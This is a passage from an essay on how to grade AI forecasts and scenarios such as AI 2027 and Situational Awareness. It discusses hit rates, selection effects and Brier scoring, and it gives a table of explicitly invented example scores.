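A 53% hit rate is more impressive if the predicted events were unlikely. The report's editors argue that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of their predictions concern unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular takeover. They are right, but they don't give the probabilities needed to judge the result. A forecaster with no special insight would expect about 15 hits if the 59 events had an average chance of 25%, which would make 31 impressive, but about 30 if the average chance was 50%.

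Loose wording also affects the grades. One prediction was that a Chinese laboratory would overtake American ones on a major leaderboard. The 2026 State of AI Report counts this as a hit because Kimi K3 led a web development ranking in July, though the editors point out that this was a lead on only one kind of task. They also gave partial credit for predicting that opposition to data centres would sway some of the 2026 elections, but they did so before the November elections. It would have been better to leave that prediction open.

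Outsiders have graded Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027, several times. One grading, *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), marks three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. It also states what evidence would change each verdict, so readers can check whether the grading follows its own rules.

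The clear miss is the prediction that open-source models would fade. In the comments on *How did Leo do*, another evaluation of the essay, the scorecard's author puts the leading Chinese open models about three to six months behind the frontier. Others dispute the verdict. *AI 2027* predicts that Chinese models will be about six months behind in mid-2026, and its writers count a similar gap as a hit, although the same gap is used as evidence against the essay's prediction.

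The scorecard also gives Aschenbrenner no credit for revenue, because he had sketched about $100 billion a year and the most generous estimate in March 2026 was about $60 billion. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion, so a grader might then have decided differently, depending on which companies counted.

Sceptics have mostly done worse than optimists at forecasting what AI can do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen.

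| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Most forecasters: an 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | AI reached it in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: $90 billion in revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| *AI 2027*: $38 billion in revenue for the largest AI company in September 2026 | Around $65 billion at Anthropic |
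| AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024: AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054 | AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have yet to validate it |

Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so these results support his side. But by his own scoring, two of his five formal forecasts were much too slow. Like most forecasters, he correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now. So far, then, people who doubted the technology have a worse record than people who doubted it would quickly change the economy.

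FutureSearch, which contributed a slower forecast to *AI 2027*, partly belongs to the second group. Its forecasters thought that companies might put commercial success ahead of the race to AGI. In a later review of their forecast, they explain that they had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected, a prediction that nobody can grade yet.

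The optimists do badly when a different set of claims is graded. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 of the loudest public predictions about AI. By August 2026, five had been settled, and only one of those, an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. The misses included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The ledger and Todd can both be right, because the people who make the loudest predictions don't represent forecasters as a whole.

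### What a good grade can't prove

Kokotajlo's scenarios get attention partly because the first one predicted events well. Suppose 20 people each write a scenario with ten claims, each with an independent 50% chance of being right. Any one writer has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight right by luck, but there is about a 67% chance that at least one of the 20 will. If readers remember only that writer, they will overestimate her skill. A fair test would grade every scenario from the same workshop or contest, including the forgotten ones. This selection effect is less of a problem for *AI 2027*, because it was famous before most of its predictions came due.

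Writers who grade their own scenarios have to interpret their own vague sentences. Knowing what they meant helps, but it also makes excuses easier to find. Lifland and Kokotajlo were often strict with themselves, and they published their predictions and verdicts in a spreadsheet that anyone can check. An outsider could still disagree with them about the survey on public attention or the choice of curve for time horizons.

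Easy predictions can also hide failures on hard ones. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that one passage, about companies training AI to follow a written list of rules, was already true when they published it. A reader who grades by counting correct sentences would give it as much credit as a correct revenue prediction. Some important claims can't be graded yet. One commenter on their post complained that nobody can check whether a model is really "aligned" until something goes wrong.

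Even a good grade on hard early predictions may be only weak evidence for the later ones. Suppose a reader thinks a scenario's later period of fast progress has a 20% chance of happening. The early predictions had a 90% chance of all coming true if that period happens, and a 70% chance if progress slows instead. When they all come true, she should raise her estimate only from 20% to 24%.

Kokotajlo told Collier that his first scenario should give people some trust in the second, *AI 2027*, but "not infinite" trust. *AI 2027* covers fewer years, which makes it easier to get right, but it covers more changes in technology, including AI that keeps learning, new designs and an intelligence explosion. His success in predicting chatbots and agents is evidence that he can reason about what developers will try next. It is weaker evidence about how fast AI can improve itself, because the first scenario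 stopped before that.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thinks past failed predictions matter less than what happens next. This is sensible for somebody with new evidence about AI. But most readers can't judge that evidence themselves and have to decide whom to trust, so a fair record of past predictions is valuable to them.

### Fixing the score before publication

A writer can avoid many of these disputes by publishing grading rules with the scenario. The following procedure would take her a few extra days.

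1. She lists every claim to be graded, with a date, a source for the answer and a probability. Other sentences in the story don't count for or against her.
2. She sorts the claims into categories and gives each a weight. A category with seven claims then counts no more than one with two, unless she wants it to.
3. For each quantity, she publishes the starting value and the predicted curve. She also decides how to calculate the pace, and what happens if someone later corrects the starting value.
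4. She names two graders who had no part in the scenario, and they work separately before comparing verdicts. They leave a claim open until its date has passed.
5. Nobody removes a claim because it is old or embarrassing. New claims get a separate score.
6. She publishes a simple rival forecast for the same claims. It extends each measured trend at its rate over the past two years, and for other events it uses how often similar ones have happened.

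The rival forecast matters most, because it shows how much the writer added to what anyone could have predicted with a ruler. She can compare the two with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. (Mellers and colleagues' version counts both possible answers, which doubles the numbers.)

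The claims, probabilities and outcomes below are invented.

| Claim for the end of 2028 | Writer | Rival | Happened? | Writer's score | Rival's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI company passes $400 billion in annualised revenue | 70% | 60% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| The 80% time horizon passes one work-month | 80% | 50% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| A leading company keeps its best model secret for six months | 60% | 20% | No | 0.36 | 0.04 |
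| The American government takes over an AI company | 10% | 2% | No | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Average | | | | 0.125 | 0.113 |

The writer was on the right side of 50% for three claims out of four, but the simple forecast scored slightly better because she was too confident about the secret model. If that one event had happened, she would have scored better than the simple forecast, so four claims are far too few to judge anyone. She would want dozens of claims that don't all depend on the same trend.

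Cotra uses a simpler design that also works for small sets. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she chose five subjects, including video games and mathematics, and named one task in each that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of 2026, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. If her probabilities are right, AI should do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. If it does two or fewer of the easier ones, she should suspect that she was too optimistic, because with five independent 80% chances that would happen only about 6% of the time.

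Cotra delegated much of the scoring to AI models, which could make regular grading easier. In the 2025 grading of "What 2026 Looks Like", the model o3-mini graded poorly. Its scores differed from the human grader's by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2, and it graded a prediction about 2030 as though that year had already passed. It had no access to the web, and newer models are probably much better. But since a model's developer has a stake in many predictions about AI, people should still check a random sample of the verdicts.
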